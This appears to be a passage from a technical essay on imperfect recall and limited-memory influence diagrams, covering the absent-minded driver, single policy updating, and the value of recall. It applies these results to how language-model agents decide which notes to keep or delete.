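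In the coin problem, anyone who knows how the officer chose the order can infer from it how the coin landed. In larger problems, an order usually carries much less information than the facts behind it. The officer may have seen the enemy in any of a thousand positions, but the order is only to fire or hold. This is enough because those are the artillery's only options and the officer has already worked out which is better.

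However, the order only covers the choice the officer foresaw. If friendly troops move into the area after the order arrives, the artillery officer can't tell whether the order still makes sense, whereas someone who knew the enemy's position could reconsider. An agent that notes "skip the invoices table" without giving the reason will have the same problem if someone later repairs the table. Storing a conclusion takes less space and saves the agent from repeating the reasoning, but storing the facts lets it reason again when circumstances change.

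The officer example doesn't show that the agent should switch in the original coin problem. If the later self can receive "say heads" in one situation and "say tails" in the other, it can tell them apart, so they no longer belong to the same information set. Halpern and Pass credit this point to a 1997 paper by Halpern. If an agent always knows its current strategy and can change it, the information sets no longer describe what it knows. A language-model agent reads stored instructions as text, just as it reads stored facts, and different texts put it in different information sets.

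The conflict therefore disappears once the model specifies whether the agent can pass on a change of plan to its later self. If it can't, switching loses money. If it can at no cost, it should plan from the start to leave itself an instruction, and then has no reason to abandon that plan after either result. The agent goes wrong only when it judges its options as if its new intention will last, even though nothing will record it.

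### Which changes of plan should count?

Halpern and Pass leave the information sets as they are and limit the changes the agent may consider. In their main approach, the agent chooses a strategy at the start, commits to it and remembers it. The strategy must also be at least as good as any permitted change at every information set.

At a given information set, the agent may consider changing its action there and at any information set that comes after it. Halpern and Pass count one information set as coming after another only if every decision point in it follows some decision point in the earlier one. The information set where the agent names a side does not come after the one where it sees heads, because the agent can also reach it after tails. On seeing heads, the agent can therefore consider continuing, but it has to assume that it will then say "tails" and lose 6, so it keeps to the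 plan.

This test also accepts the worse plan of continuing after heads and saying "heads", but stopping after tails. On seeing tails, the agent can only consider continuing and saying "heads", which would lose 2. So it has no reason to leave this plan, even though the plan averages 2.5 rather than 3. Battigalli's own test, which also limits what the agent may revise, accepts a similarly inferior plan in his variant.

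Halpern and Pass therefore let the agent consider changes at several information sets together. Whenever the agent names a side, it has already seen either heads or tails. If it reviews both cases at once, it may change all three of its choices, and only the plan worth 3 leaves it no better alternative. A planning stage before the coin toss would have the same effect. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in their sense.

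The approach gives a sensible answer, but it assumes that the agent will keep its commitment. Halpern and Pass call it problematic to assume that an agent will know its strategy later if it can reconsider that strategy along the way. For such agents they use a separate definition, based on a modified game in which switching strategies causes less trouble. In a shorter paper with the same title, Halpern and Pass (2016) write that their main approach is particularly well motivated when players choose an algorithm and its complexity reduces their utility. This fits a developer who writes an agent's instructions before deployment better than it fits an agent that rewrites its instructions during a task.

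### A program that can replace itself

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein also consider an agent that can replace its own decision rule. At each exit, the absent-minded driver runs a program that calculates how likely he should be to continue, then prompts him to type Y or N. If he types Y, the program applies the probability it calculated. If he types N, it erases itself and installs a new program that continues with a fixed probability *p*\* at every exit, without prompting him.

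Suppose the program has already calculated the rational answer, the ex ante optimal probability of 2/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier exit. If he estimates his location by thirding, he still expects to gain from typing N for any *p*\* between 0 and 2/3. With *p*\* = 0.05, for example, he values the new program at about 1.66 and the old one at 1.6. But if he installs the new program at the first exit, he turns off into the disastrous area on 19 trips out of 20 and averages about 0.19 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the old program.

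The only program he would never want to replace is the one that continues with probability 4/9, which is time-consistent but inferior. Piccione and Rubinstein add that one could easily find another test that this program fails. They see the example as further evidence that the model is ambiguous.

The new program gives the driver control over later exits, which Aumann and colleagues said he lacked, because it will run at the next exit whether or not he remembers installing it. He also knows that he has not already typed N, because otherwise the question would not be on the screen. If his policy is to type N, he must be at the first exit, where typing N is a mistake. If his policy is to type Y, he could be at either exit, and typing N looks attractive. Each policy therefore gives him a reason to abandon it, as happens to the driver who cannot randomise.

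An agent that edits its own standing instructions partway through a task can make the same mistake. It may judge an edit by its estimate of where it is in the task, but the new instructions will apply to every later session that reads them. The driver can avoid the loss by comparing what each program would earn over a whole trip, and the agent can similarly ask how well an instruction would have worked if every session had followed it from the start. The example shows that an edit can look better at every point where the agent considers it and still make the whole task go worse, though it doesn't show how often real agents make such edits.

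### Which memories can an agent safely drop?

Some kinds of forgetting never give an agent a reason to abandon its best plan. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, reports that Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when an agent remembers everything it has observed and forgets only its own actions, a plan is time consistent exactly when it is ex ante optimal. According to Kline, *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) extends this result to a weaker condition called A-loss recall.

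Under A-loss recall, the agent may lose some observations too, but only if it has forgotten one of its own choices that would have told two pasts apart. Formally, for any two decision points in the same information set, either the agent took the same actions at the same information sets on its way to both, or both paths pass through an earlier information set where it took different actions. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) explain that the agent remembers where it made the choice but forgets what it chose, and that it never forgets what it has learned about chance events.

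The penalty shoot-out satisfies A-loss recall because the shooter forgets only his own first pick. The coin problem does not satisfy it, because its two paths separate at the coin toss and the agent never takes different actions at a shared information set. The absent-minded driver's problem does not satisfy it either, because A-loss recall rules out absent-mindedness.

In *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček prove a result that helps explain why this kind of forgetting does no harm. An agent that follows a pure strategy can work out what it did from the strategy. If two possible pasts differ in what it chose at some information set, the strategy rules out at least one of them. With A-loss recall, the agent can therefore carry out every pure plan that it could with perfect recall. For example, a shooter who plans to go left twice doesn't need to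 remember his first pick, because he can infer it from his plan.

But the shooter does need to remember his plan. In the version where going right twice has a higher payoff, a shooter who planned to go left twice will want to switch before his first pick. The inferior plan is therefore not time consistent, as the theorem requires. The switch helps him only if he remembers it at the second pick. Battigalli shows that an inferior plan can pass his more restrictive test even when the agent forgets only its own choices. The theorem therefore depends on Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of time consistency, which lets the agent change its entire remaining plan.

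Without A-loss recall, the stable plan may be poor. Kline describes a one-player problem whose only sequential equilibrium, which is similar to a time-consistent plan but stricter, yields 1.5, although another plan yields 2. In a sequential equilibrium, the agent does as well as it can from each point onwards, but the definition doesn't require it to do well over the whole problem.

A-loss recall also makes the best plan easier to find. One-player problems with imperfect recall are NP-hard in general, even without absent-mindedness, but algorithms can solve those with A-loss recall in polynomial time. Gimbert and colleagues prove that any problem without absent-mindedness has an equivalent version with A-loss recall, but this version may be exponentially larger.

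These results suggest that an agent short of space should delete records of its own actions before records of what it has observed. If it renamed a thousand files by a fixed rule and still has the rule, it doesn't need a list of the new names. But it should keep a server's error message if a later choice depends on it.

This advice has limits. If the agent made up a file name at random, it can't work out the name from its plan. If a command can fail, the agent should record whether it worked, because that is an observation. It also needs to know which step it has reached. The agent can safely delete observations that no later choice depends on, such as the date format once it has finished the conversion script.

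The automatic context editing described earlier clears old tool results, which are mostly observations. This does little harm if the agent can repeat the call and get the same result, but a repeated call won't recover an error message that the server showed only once.

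## How can memory be modelled as a decision?

An agent may still have more information than it can store after deleting everything that no later choice depends on. To decide what to keep, it needs a model that treats storing information as a choice like any other. Influence diagrams, which the decision analysts Howard and Matheson introduced in the early 1980s, can provide such a model.

An influence diagram is a graph with chance nodes for random events, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and value nodes for payoffs. It has one node for each variable, so it stays small when a game tree, which has a separate branch for every possible course of events, would be enormous.

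### What the arrows mean

An arrow into a chance node means the event's probabilities depend on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a value node means the payoff depends on the variable the arrow comes from. Value nodes have no outgoing arrows, and the agent's total utility is the sum of their payoffs. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the variable's value when it makes that decision.

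Traditional influence diagrams also carry a no-forgetting assumption, under which the agent remembers at each decision everything it knew at earlier ones. Modellers often treat the extra arrows this requires as implied and don't draw them. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) drops the assumption. In its limited-memory influence diagrams, or LIMIDs, the agent knows only the variables with arrows into the present decision.

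Their main example is a farmer who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy, or 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can inject it for 100 kroner. The test misses one sick pig in five and gives a false alarm for one healthy pig in ten. If the farmer keeps full records, his rule for the third injection must cover 32 combinations of test results and earlier treatments. With twelve monthly visits, the last rule would cover more than eight million. A farmer who keeps no records knows only the latest test result and the pig's age, so each month's rule covers two cases.

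Keeping records raises the best plan's average earnings only from 727 kroner to 729. The best plan with records never treats in the first month. It treats in the second if both tests so far were positive, and in the third if the latest test was positive or both earlier ones were. The farmer could follow this plan with just a single mark on the pig. After the first visit the mark would show whether the test was positive, and after the second whether both were. But the diagram without records has no node for such a mark, so it leaves out this option.

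### The expected utility of a plan

The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. A policy for a decision *d*, written δ*_d*, gives a probability for each option, for every combination of values that the parents of *d* can take. Each combination is one information set, because the agent cannot tell apart two situations in which the parents have the same values. A strategy *q* contains one policy for every decision. It gives each complete assignment of values *x* the probability

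*f_q*(*x*) = ∏*_r* *p_r*(*x_r* | parents of *r*) × ∏*_d* δ*_d*(*x_d* | parents of *d*),

where *r* runs over the chance nodes and *d* over the decisions. The expected utility of the strategy is

EU(*q*) = Σ*_x* *f_q*(*x*) *U*(*x*),

where *U*(*x*) adds up the payoffs at all the value nodes. The agent can choose the policies δ*_d*, but the probabilities *p_r* belong to the problem.

### Adding a memory node

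A memory node is a decision whose value is what the agent stores. It has arrows from the observations the agent could record and an arrow to the later decision that uses the record. No arrow runs directly from the observations to the later decision, so they can affect it only through what the agent stored. The number of values the node can take sets the size of the memory. If storing information lowers the agent's utility, an arrow from the memory node to a value node can represent this.

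Suppose an agent sees two fair coins, X and Y, and can store one bit. Later it has to name the side that one of the coins showed. The question is about X with probability 0.3, for a prize of 10, and about Y with probability 0.7, for a prize of 4. When it guesses, the agent knows which coin the question is about and what the bit is, but it no longer knows how the coins landed. Its expected utility is

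0.3 × 10 × P(right about X) + 0.7 × 4 × P(right about Y),

or 3 times the first probability plus 2.8 times the second.

| What the agent stores | Right about X | Right about Y | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| Y | 1/2 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Whether both coins are heads | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4.35 |
| X | 1 | 1/2 | 4.4 |
| Both coins (needs two bits) | 1 | 1 | 5.8 |

The agent does best to store X, although the question is more often about Y. The third storage rule in the table records whether both coins are heads instead of copying either one. If both are heads, the agent knows everything. If not, each coin is tails with probability 2/3, so "tails" is a good guess about either. An agent that summarises its notes makes a similar choice when it keeps a little information about many things instead of preserving one of them exactly. Here the compromise earns less than copying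 X but more than copying Y. None of the 16 ways to set one bit from two coins earns more than 4.4.

### Improving one rule at a time

In a problem this small, the agent can compare every plan. For larger ones, Lauritzen and Nilsson propose single policy updating, which improves one decision's policy while the others stay fixed. Madsen and Nilsson (2001), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, break each update into three steps:

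1. Retract: remove the current policy for one decision and leave the others in place.
2. Optimise: find the policy for that decision that gives the highest expected utility, given the others.
3. Replace: put the new policy into the strategy.

The method then moves to another decision. A cycle updates every policy once, and the method stops when a further cycle does not change expected utility.

For the farmer without records, Lauritzen and Nilsson start from a strategy that treats the pig at random, which earns 644 kroner on average. They update the third month first. The best rule there is to treat if the test is positive, which raises the average to 667. The same rule is best for the second month and raises the average to 690. For the first month, the best rule is never to treat, which raises the average to 727. Another cycle of updates changes nothing. The farmer has only 64 pure strategies,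 so Lauritzen and Nilsson could evaluate them all and confirm that this one is the best.

Expected utility never falls during this process, because each update can keep the old policy. If each update chooses a pure policy, the process must eventually stop, since there are only finitely many pure policies. It ends at a strategy that no change to a single policy can improve. The causal and evidential equilibria of the driver's problem meet the same condition when there is no absent-mindedness, and they too can be worse than the best plan.

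### How the method gets stuck

In the coin problem, the method improves two rules, one for storing and one for guessing. Suppose the agent starts by storing Y and guessing heads regardless of the bit's value, which gives an expected utility of 2.9.

The method updates the guessing rule first. If the question is about Y, the agent should now repeat the stored bit, which is always right. If the question is about X, the bit doesn't help, so heads and tails are equally good guesses. Suppose the method leaves this part of the rule unchanged, so the agent keeps saying "heads". Expected utility rises to 4.3.

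The method next reconsiders the storing rule. Because the agent will say "heads" to any question about X, the bit matters only for questions about Y, and storing Y is still best. Another cycle changes nothing, so the method stops at 4.3.

The agent would have to change both rules to reach 4.4. If it started storing X but still guessed by the old rule, it would repeat X's result when asked about Y. It would then be right about each coin only half the time, and its expected utility would fall to 2.9. If it changed only the guessing rule, it would gain nothing, because the bit contains no information about X. Each rule is the best reply to the other. The method would stay stuck even if the prize for X rose to 1,000, even though storing X would then be worth 301.4 and storing Y only 152.8.

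The method gets stuck only if it breaks the tie between heads and tails with an answer about X that ignores the stored bit. Suppose instead that the agent repeats the bit when asked about X as well. While the bit still records Y, this guess is right half of the time, and expected utility stays at 4.3. If the coins agree, one bit answers both questions. If they differ, recording X is worth 3 and recording Y is worth 2.8, so the next update switches to storing X, and expected utility rises to 4.4. Saying the opposite of the bit would also work, because the next update would then store the opposite of X.

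The agent could also break the tie by occasionally storing X instead of Y. The stored bit would then match X slightly more than half of the time, so repeating it would be strictly better than ignoring it. Occasionally storing a random bit would not break the tie, since a random bit matches X only half of the time.

Lauritzen and Nilsson say that it usually helps to start from a random strategy. In the coin problem, the result then depends heavily on chance. If the agent sets the bit at random, all 16 pure guessing rules are equally good. Suppose the method picks one of them at random and then updates the storing rule. Expected utility reaches 4.4 half of the time and 4.3 a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, the chosen guessing rule ignores the bit for both questions, so expected utility stays at 2.9. Changing only the storing rule then gains nothing because the agent ignores the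 bit, and changing only the guessing rule may gain nothing because the bit holds no useful information. Training that improves the writing and reading of notes separately could stall in the same way.

### Why memory makes the order of decisions matter

Single policy updating always finds the best plan if the diagram is soluble. In a soluble diagram, the decisions can be ordered so that the method can optimise each rule without knowing the rules for earlier decisions. It starts with the last decision and finds a rule that is best whatever the agent does at the others. It then fixes this rule, which turns the decision into a chance node, and moves back to the decision before it.

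Lauritzen and Nilsson give a graphical test for whether a decision can go first in this process. A decision passes if, once we know the values of its parents and which option the agent takes, also knowing the other decisions and the values of their parents would not help us predict the payoffs it can affect.

Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) prove in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* that every traditional influence diagram is soluble. The last decision always passes the test because an agent that forgets nothing knows all its earlier choices and what it knew when it made them. Once the last decision is fixed, the one before it passes too. According to Madsen and Nilsson, a single pass from the last decision to the first is then enough if the method starts from uniformly random policies.

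In the coin problem, the best storing rule and the best guessing rule depend on each other. The best guess about X depends on what the bit means, which depends on the storing rule. The best storing rule depends on which questions the agent will use the bit to answer. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mutual dependence between a job applicant who sends a signal and an employer who reads it. The employer cannot tell what the signal indicates about the applicant without knowing how applicants choose their signals. Fox and colleagues draw an arrow from one rule to another when the choice of the second can depend on the first. In the coin problem, these arrows form a loop between the storing rule and the guessing rule.

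A bigger memory does not remove the loop, because solubility depends on the arrows and not on how many values each node can take. With two bits, the agent could store both coins and earn 5.8. But if its guessing rule ignores the memory and its storing rule always writes the same thing, changing only one rule will not raise its expected utility above 2.9.

Some forms of storage avoid the problem. If a program compresses the agent's context by a fixed rule, the stored text is a chance node and only the guess remains to be optimised. The agent could also decide which coin to record before seeing either, and label the record with the coin's name, though this is in effect a decision about what to look at rather than what to forget. In the diagram, this choice has no parents, and both the choice and the recorded result have arrows to the guess. The guessing rule can now be optimised first, and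 the best rule is to repeat the result if the question is about the recorded coin. Comparing 4.4 with 4.3 then settles which coin to record.

The loop returns whenever the agent's decision to store something depends on what it has seen. In the database job, for example, the agent could infer format B from a missing note only if it knew the storing rule.

When a diagram is not soluble, we can add arrows to find an upper limit on how far a plan falls short of the best one. Lauritzen and Nilsson do this for the pig by letting the farmer also see last month's test result, treatment and true state of health. No real farmer could know the pig's true health, but the new diagram is soluble and its best plan earns 732 kroner. More information cannot make the best plan worse, so the plan worth 727 is at most 5 kroner short of the best one without records. This check would be less useful for the coins.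 Adding arrows from both coins to the guess gives an upper bound of 5.8, so we still cannot tell whether a plan worth 4.3 can be improved.

### Which arrows the agent can do without

Lauritzen and Nilsson also give a test for information that a decision does not need. An arrow from a variable into a decision is unnecessary if the variable gives no further information about the payoffs the decision can affect, once we know the decision's other parents and the option taken. Removing such an arrow never lowers the expected utility of the best plan. The test uses only the graph, so a designer can apply it before assigning any probabilities or utilities.

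*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, and try to leave it empty at the end. Knowing the previous player's move doesn't help if each player can see how many balls are in the urn, but it may help if they can't.

Whether an agent can safely delete a record depends on what other information it will have when it later makes a decision. Two records may each be unnecessary as long as the agent keeps the other, so after deleting one, it has to check again whether it can delete the second.

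### How hard it is to find the best plan

A LIMID always has a best strategy that uses no randomisation, as Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019) note in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*. However, there may be far too many of these pure strategies to find the best one by comparing them all. Mauá and colleagues give the example of a single decision with ten options and four parents that take three values each, which has 10⁸¹ possible rules.

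Traditional influence diagrams avoid this search because dynamic programming can solve them one decision at a time, from last to first. In *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012), Mauá and colleagues explain that this may no longer work without the no-forgetting assumption. They prove that deciding whether any strategy beats a given target is NP-complete, even when no variable has more than three values and the diagram has no loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Their proof uses the hardest form of the urn game, where players see neither the urn nor one another's moves.

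Even finding a strategy close to the best is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a strategy within a fixed factor of the best, even for diagrams whose shape is close to a tree. Mauá and colleagues find an efficient approximation method for such diagrams when there is also a fixed limit on the number of values each variable can take. A one-bit memory can meet this condition, but a notes file can contain an enormous number of different texts.

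These results describe the worst cases, but exact algorithms can solve many problems of moderate size. An algorithm by Mauá and colleagues builds strategies piece by piece and discards any partial strategy that another dominates. It solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies.

Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013) use forgetting to reduce computation in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*. Their algorithm merges histories that differ only in ways the agent will not remember, then searches what follows only once. In one example, a robot in a maze remembers its earlier moves but not its earlier sensor readings. They assume that the agent never regains information it has forgotten, which does not hold for an agent that can reopen an old file.

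Parmentier and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that commercial software can solve. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) finds that this translation works well when the same pattern of events and decisions repeats over time, but poorly for many other diagrams. The paper's own formulation is much faster for problems that have no such pattern, involve few decisions, and have variables that can take many values. It also accepts constraints on the strategy, so a designer could require the agent always to store certain observations and then look for the best plan that does so.

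Existing software may not warn users about these difficulties. According to Terho and colleagues, the default algorithm in Hugin stops when no change to a single rule helps, so it can miss the best plan in a LIMID. The algorithms in GeNIe, another program, assume perfect recall. Under that assumption, the agent in the coin problem would earn 5.8, which it cannot do with one bit.

### When several decisions share one rule

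An ordinary LIMID can represent an agent that forgets what it saw or did, but not one that has lost track of which decision it is facing. Every decision node has its own policy, so the agent can follow a different rule at each. If we draw the absent-minded driver's two exits as two decision nodes with no arrows into them, one available strategy is to continue at the first and turn off at the second. This strategy earns 4, but the driver cannot follow it because he doesn't know which exit he has reached.

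Fox and colleagues say that earlier work on influence diagrams had not modelled absent-mindedness. They model it by giving each decision rule its own node, with an arrow to the decision it governs. An absent-minded agent has one rule node with arrows to several decisions, and the agent makes a new random draw from the same probabilities at each one. Decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and their parents can take the same combinations of values. With a shared rule, the driver's expected payoff is again 4*p* − 3*p*², where *p* is his probability of continuing.

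The rule nodes also separate cases that otherwise look alike. Without them, the diagrams for the penalty shoot-out and the driver both have two decisions with no arrow between them. The shooter has two rules because he knows which pick he is making, while the driver has only one.

When each decision has its own rule, each policy appears only once in each product in the formula for expected utility. Expected utility is therefore linear in the probabilities of any one policy, and some pure policy is always among the best. When decisions share a rule, that rule can appear several times in the same product, which is where the driver's *p*² comes from. The best probability can then lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the best strategy may require randomisation. Single policy updating would also have to change, because it could no longer pick the best option for each combination of parent values separately.

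Fox and colleagues represent a mixed strategy by adding a decision at the start, with an arrow to every later decision. The agent makes its random draw at this first decision, and the result is available at all the later ones. The arrows show the memory that Tewolde and colleagues said a mixed strategy relies on.

A language model uses the same weights at every step, so it is natural to model it as an agent that applies one rule at every step to the text in its context. Fox and colleagues' definition would count any such agent as absent-minded. The definition is too broad if the text always includes a step number, because the agent then never sees the same text twice in one run.

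A memory node can record how many exits the driver has passed. Suppose he starts with a blank card and can mark it when he passes an exit. He can then use the same rule at both exits: continue and mark the card if it is blank, and turn off if it is marked. This earns him 4 on every trip.

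## When is it rational to forget?

The free blank card raises the driver's earnings from 4/3 to 4 per trip. More generally, a lone agent does at least as well with more memory as with less if its preferences stay fixed, memory uses up no resources and it follows an ex ante optimal plan.

The proof starts from the forgetful agent's best plan, which has one rule for each information set *I*. With better recall, the agent can tell apart more situations, so *I* splits into smaller sets. The agent can ignore the new distinctions and apply its old rule for *I* in every one of these sets. Each course of events then has the same probability as before, so expected utility is the same. The best plan with recall must be at least as good as this copied plan.

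*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) expresses this comparison as a ratio called the value of recall, which is the utility an agent gets with perfect recall divided by the utility it gets without it. For a lone agent that plans optimally, the ratio is never below 1.

A measure of the value of recall should restore only what the agent once knew, so Berker and colleagues split the information sets no further than perfect recall requires. In one of their examples, the best plan is worth 2/3 without perfect recall and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two, is 9/4. If the agent also learned the result of a chance event it had never observed, it would earn 2 and the ratio would rise to 3, but the extra gain would come from new information.

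The distinction between missing and forgotten information depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. Berker and colleagues show that a modeller can turn any missing information into forgotten information by adding a step where the agent sees the information but has only one available action. A language-model agent goes through many such steps, because much of what enters its context does not affect what it does next.

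### Thresholds for keeping and deleting

The copying argument fails if the agent has no room for the extra information, must spend resources on it, or cannot ignore it. These three reasons to forget apply even to an agent that acts alone and trusts its later selves. Agents that distrust their later selves or deal with other players can have further reasons.

Suppose *V*(*S*) is the expected utility, before subtracting storage costs, of the best plan the agent can make with the records in *S*. A record *i* in *S* is worth *V*(*S*) − *V*(*S* without *i*). The agent should keep the record if this difference exceeds the cost of storing it, and delete it if the difference is smaller.

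In the two-coin problem, the best plan was worth 2.9 with no memory, 4.4 with one bit and 5.8 with two. The first bit therefore adds 1.5 and the second adds 1.4. Suppose each bit stored also subtracts the same amount from the plan's value. The agent should store both coins if that amount is below 1.4, only X if it is between 1.4 and 1.5, and nothing if it is above 1.5.

When space is limited, storing something means giving up the value of whatever it displaces. An agent with room for one bit gains 1.4 by storing Y, but gives up the 1.5 it could have gained by storing X.

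The threshold for keeping a record also depends on which other records the agent keeps. Suppose the agent will have to say whether the two coins match, for a prize of 4, and must decide which coins to record before it sees either. With no records, it guesses and earns 2 on average. Recording one coin doesn't help, but recording both raises its earnings to 4. If each record costs 0.7, the agent should keep both and earn 2.6 after costs. An agent that starts with no records and considers adding one at a time would add none.

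If the agent pays only for the notes it writes, it can also save by leaving some out. In the original two-coin problem, it could write a note about Y only if Y lands tails, and read a missing note as heads, much like the agent in the database job. It would then pay for a note half the time, so this is worthwhile at any price below 2.8 per note.

Storing a result can do harm even when storage is free, if the agent reads its notes badly. Suppose that when both results are in its notes, it reads the wrong line with probability *e*. The wrong line gives the right answer half of the time, so the agent earns 5.8 − 2.9*e*. With only X in its notes, it earns 4.4. It should therefore leave out Y if *e* is above about 0.48. The copying argument doesn't apply because this agent cannot reliably ignore the second line. In a long file, an extra line can interfere with the use of every other line, so the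 agent has to consider that harm when deciding whether to add the line. Clearer labels may be better than deletion, since they reduce the errors without losing the information.

Computation can also reduce an agent's utility, as in Halpern and Pass's model. Forgetting a fact then saves the agent from comparing all the rules that depend on it.

### Information that can never matter

An agent can safely delete a record that is worth nothing, even if storing it takes few resources. Sometimes the structure of the problem is enough to identify such records. In an influence diagram, the value of information of a variable for a decision is the expected utility of the best plan with an arrow from the variable to the decision, minus that of the best plan without that arrow. Lauritzen and Nilsson's graphical test finds arrows for which this difference is zero whatever the probabilities and payoffs.

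Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that the test is complete for diagrams with a single decision. If the test does not rule out a variable, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes that variable valuable, so no test based only on the graph can do better. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The school affects the quality of a student's education, and so the grade, while gender has no effect on performance. The test shows that the predictor can drop gender, but it does not rule out high school.

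To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which the agent needs the variable to decode its other observations. Finding a correlation isn't enough, because a variable may be correlated with the payoff without changing the best choice. Suppose an agent knows whether the coins X and Y match and has to name Y for a prize of 1. X alone gives no clue about Y, but an agent that remembers X can work out Y and always win. Without X, it wins half the time, so remembering X is worth 1/2.

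*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the result to soluble diagrams with several decisions. The procedure removes arrows that the test identifies as unnecessary, one at a time, until none are left. The order of removal does not affect the final diagram, and any observation that still has its arrow can be valuable in some problem with the same graph.

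The procedure can keep a worthless record if the graph doesn't show why it is worthless. If the notes from two sessions contain copies of the same error message, the agent can delete one without losing information. But the graph doesn't show that the copies always match, so the procedure keeps both.

The completeness result also does not cover an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices and its payoff depends on both. The test keeps the arrow from the first choice to the second, but van Merwijk and colleagues point out that remembering the first choice has no value. Like the penalty shooter, the agent can infer that choice from its plan.

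Most diagrams with memory nodes are insoluble, so this result doesn't cover them. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) begins with a very small case. An agent sees a coin when it makes its first decision. When it makes its second, it sees only the first decision and has to name the side the coin landed on. The first decision is in effect a one-bit memory, and using it to copy the coin lets the agent win every time instead of half the time. No existing graphical test could establish whether the arrow between the two decisions could ever matter.

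Carey and colleagues prove that in a wide class of diagrams, including this one, every observation can be valuable in some problem. Lee and Bareinboim proposed a more powerful test in 2020, which can rule out some arrows in insoluble diagrams. Carey and colleagues show that part of one of its conditions is necessary, but whether the whole test is complete is still unknown. A designer whose agent keeps notes can therefore identify some useless records, but no known test identifies every one that the graph could reveal.

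One of their constructions also shows how the value of one memory can depend on the size of another. Chance generates a code of two binary digits and picks one of the two positions. An intermediate session sees the position and the digit there, then leaves a note. The final session reads the note and has to name one digit of the code and its position. A two-bit note can give both the position and the digit, so the final session gains nothing by remembering the position. With a one-bit note, the final session always succeeds if it remembers the position, but at best three times in four if it doesn't, so remembering the position is worth 1/4. The arrows are the same in both cases.

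### How much recall can be worth

Graphical tests can show that a memory is worthless, but they don't measure how much a useful memory is worth. Berker and colleagues find limits on the value of recall for a single agent that plans optimally and whose payoffs are never negative.

In a problem with no chance events and no absent-mindedness, the value of recall is 1. The agent can pick the ending it likes best and plan every action on the way there. It visits each information set at most once, so the plan never needs two actions at the same set. Imperfect recall can therefore cause a loss only if the problem involves chance or absent-mindedness.

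With absent-mindedness, the path to the best ending may require different actions at the same information set. Suppose the path to an ending *z* visits a set *n* times and takes action *a* on *n_a* of those visits. An agent that cannot tell the visits apart can choose *a* with probability *n_a*/*n* each time. If there are no chance events, it then reaches *z* with probability

α(*z*) = ∏ (*n_a*/*n*)^(*n_a*),

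where the product covers every action on the path at every set that the path visits more than once. An agent with perfect recall can reach the best ending *z*\* for certain, so the value of recall is at most 1/α(*z*\*).

Berker and colleagues reach this limit with a game in which a player called Lenny must choose left for the first half of *n* rounds and right for the second half. His memory resets after each round, and one wrong move ends the game with no payoff. He would always win with recall, but without it he can do no better than toss a fair coin each round, which wins the game with probability 1/2*ⁿ*. The value of recall is therefore 2*ⁿ*, which is 16 for four rounds and 1,024 for ten.

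The absent-minded driver must continue once and turn off once to get home, so α is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the bound is 4. He earns 4 with recall and 4/3 without it, so the actual value of recall is 4 ÷ 4/3 = 3. The bound is higher because it includes only the payoff from trips on which a coin-tossing driver gets home, which contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1 to his expected payoff. He also reaches the motel on some trips, and he can do better than a fair coin by continuing more often. If the motel's payoff were 0, tossing a fair coin would be his best rule and would earn 1, so the value of recall would equal the bound of 4.

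Ratios like these depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff in the driver's problem would leave his choices unchanged, but the value of recall would fall from 3 to 15/7, or about 2.1. The difference between his earnings with and without recall would still be 8/3, which is the most he should pay for a device that counts exits. The difference is therefore more useful than the ratio for deciding what to remember.

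Chance events also limit the value of recall. Suppose there is no absent-mindedness and a fixed plan with perfect recall can lead to at most β different endings, depending on chance. An agent without recall can aim for the ending that contributes most to the plan's expected utility. That ending contributes at least 1/β of the total, so the value of recall is at most β. Berker and colleagues calculate β from the branches at each chance event and those that follow it.

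A game with a player called Dory reaches this limit. Chance picks one of *n* actions with equal probability, and Dory has to copy it twice to earn a payoff of 1. She sees the action before her first move but has forgotten it by her second. Without recall, her best strategy is to copy the action the first time and guess the second time, which succeeds with probability 1/*n*. With recall she always succeeds, so the value of recall is *n*.

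The bound can also be far too high. In the two-coin problem, β is 8 because there are eight combinations of coin results and questions, but recall only doubles what an agent with no memory can earn, from 2.9 to 5.8. The bound counts only one ending toward the forgetful agent's earnings, although a guess of "heads" is right in half of the eight cases.

When a problem has both chance and absent-mindedness, the value of recall is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even with one player, so these limits can be useful when an exact calculation is impractical. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* measures how the difficulty grows with forgetting. Its representation of a player's strategies grows in size in proportion to (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1), where *b* is the largest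 number of actions at any decision and *k* measures how much information the player can forget.

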